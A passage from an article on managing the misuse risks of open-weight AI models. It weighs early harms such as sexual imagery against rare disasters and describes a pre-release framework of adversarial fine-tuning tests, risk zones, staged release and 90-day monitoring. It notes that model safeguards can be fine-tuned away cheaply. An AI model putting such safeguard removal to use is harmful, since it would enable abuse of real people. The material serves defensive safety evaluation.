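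- Early misuse: 100% × 10,000 = 10,000 units a year
- Disaster: 1% × 5,000,000 = 50,000 units a year

The disaster is five times as serious in expectation as the early misuse, but there is a 90% chance that none will happen in ten years. Someone who judged the two by the record of those years would probably see 100,000 cases of early misuse and no disaster.

The ranking depends on the yearly probability of a disaster, which nobody knows. At 0.2%, the two harms are equal, and at 0.1% the early one is twice as large. A record without disasters is consistent with both figures. Measuring both harms in the same units also requires a moral judgement about how sexual abuse compares with death.

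Even if the disaster would be worse, spending the next pound on preventing it may not do the most good. A measure that halves the early misuse prevents 5,000 units of harm a year, while one that cuts the chance of disaster by a twentieth, from 1% to 0.95%, prevents an expected 2,500.

### What to check before release

Proposals for managing these risks are recent. A November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the technical safeguards for open-weight models immature. The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues is among the most detailed proposals. It comes from Z.AI itself and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

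Its main principle is to judge a model by what other people could turn it into. Before release, the developer tries to remove the safeguards and bring out dangerous abilities, including by fine-tuning, then compares the result with tools that people already have. If the risk remains acceptable after these changes, the model falls in the green zone and can be fully released. A yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release, and the developer holds back a red one.

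Few developers report running such tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Passing the test may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Some models resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but an attacker may be able to run that many in minutes for tens of dollars.

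The framework doesn't focus on the harms that appear first. It covers only general-purpose models near the frontier, which would exclude a specialised video generator. The red lines it adopts concern hacking, biological and chemical threats, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. None specifically concerns sexual images, the misuse most likely to appear in the first week. In the United States, a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models apparently didn't cover open ones, The Next Web reported in August 2026.

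A gradual release reveals misuse while the developer can still act. Z.AI first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered it as an online service, and published the weights last. Stable Diffusion and LLaMA both leaked while only researchers were supposed to have the weights, so a trial period is safer if the model stays on the developer's own servers.

### The first 90 days

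The framework's methods could be adapted to the invented video model as follows:

| Who | Before release | First 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test whether fine-tuning restores nudity or improves likenesses; compare with existing video and voice tools; run a hosted trial | Search hubs for altered versions on days 1, 7, 30 and 90; publish the counts; use the findings to decide on the next release |
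| Hub | Prepare checks for sexual models of real people and for files it has removed before | Record uploads from the first hour, including those it later deletes; share details of removed files with other hubs |
| Regulator or hotline | Count existing reports, so that there is a baseline | Ask which model was used, if anyone knows; publish reports alongside the amount of searching; measure how fast sites remove abuse |

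In many countries it is a crime to make AI-generated CSAM, even to find out whether a model can produce it, so developers may have to rely on indirect tests or authorised specialists.

Tse and colleagues suggest tracking a model after its release through indirect signs, such as altered versions on public hubs and abuse of similar closed services. Casper and colleagues describe methods that can infer from a model's weights alone which model it descends from, which would help when an uploader hides the origin. These methods would find shared tools much more reliably than private use.

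Monitoring a model for 90 days after release suits the harms that appear early. It would have caught the first recorded misuse of HunyuanVideo, which came after 85 days, but missed that of LLaMA, which came after about four months. It would not have helped with the rise in AI-assisted hacking.

It makes sense to check for late harms again when something changes, regardless of the model's age. For example, a new attack program or a better fine-tuning method can suddenly make old weights more dangerous. The developer can then still warn defenders and reconsider whether to publish the next model.
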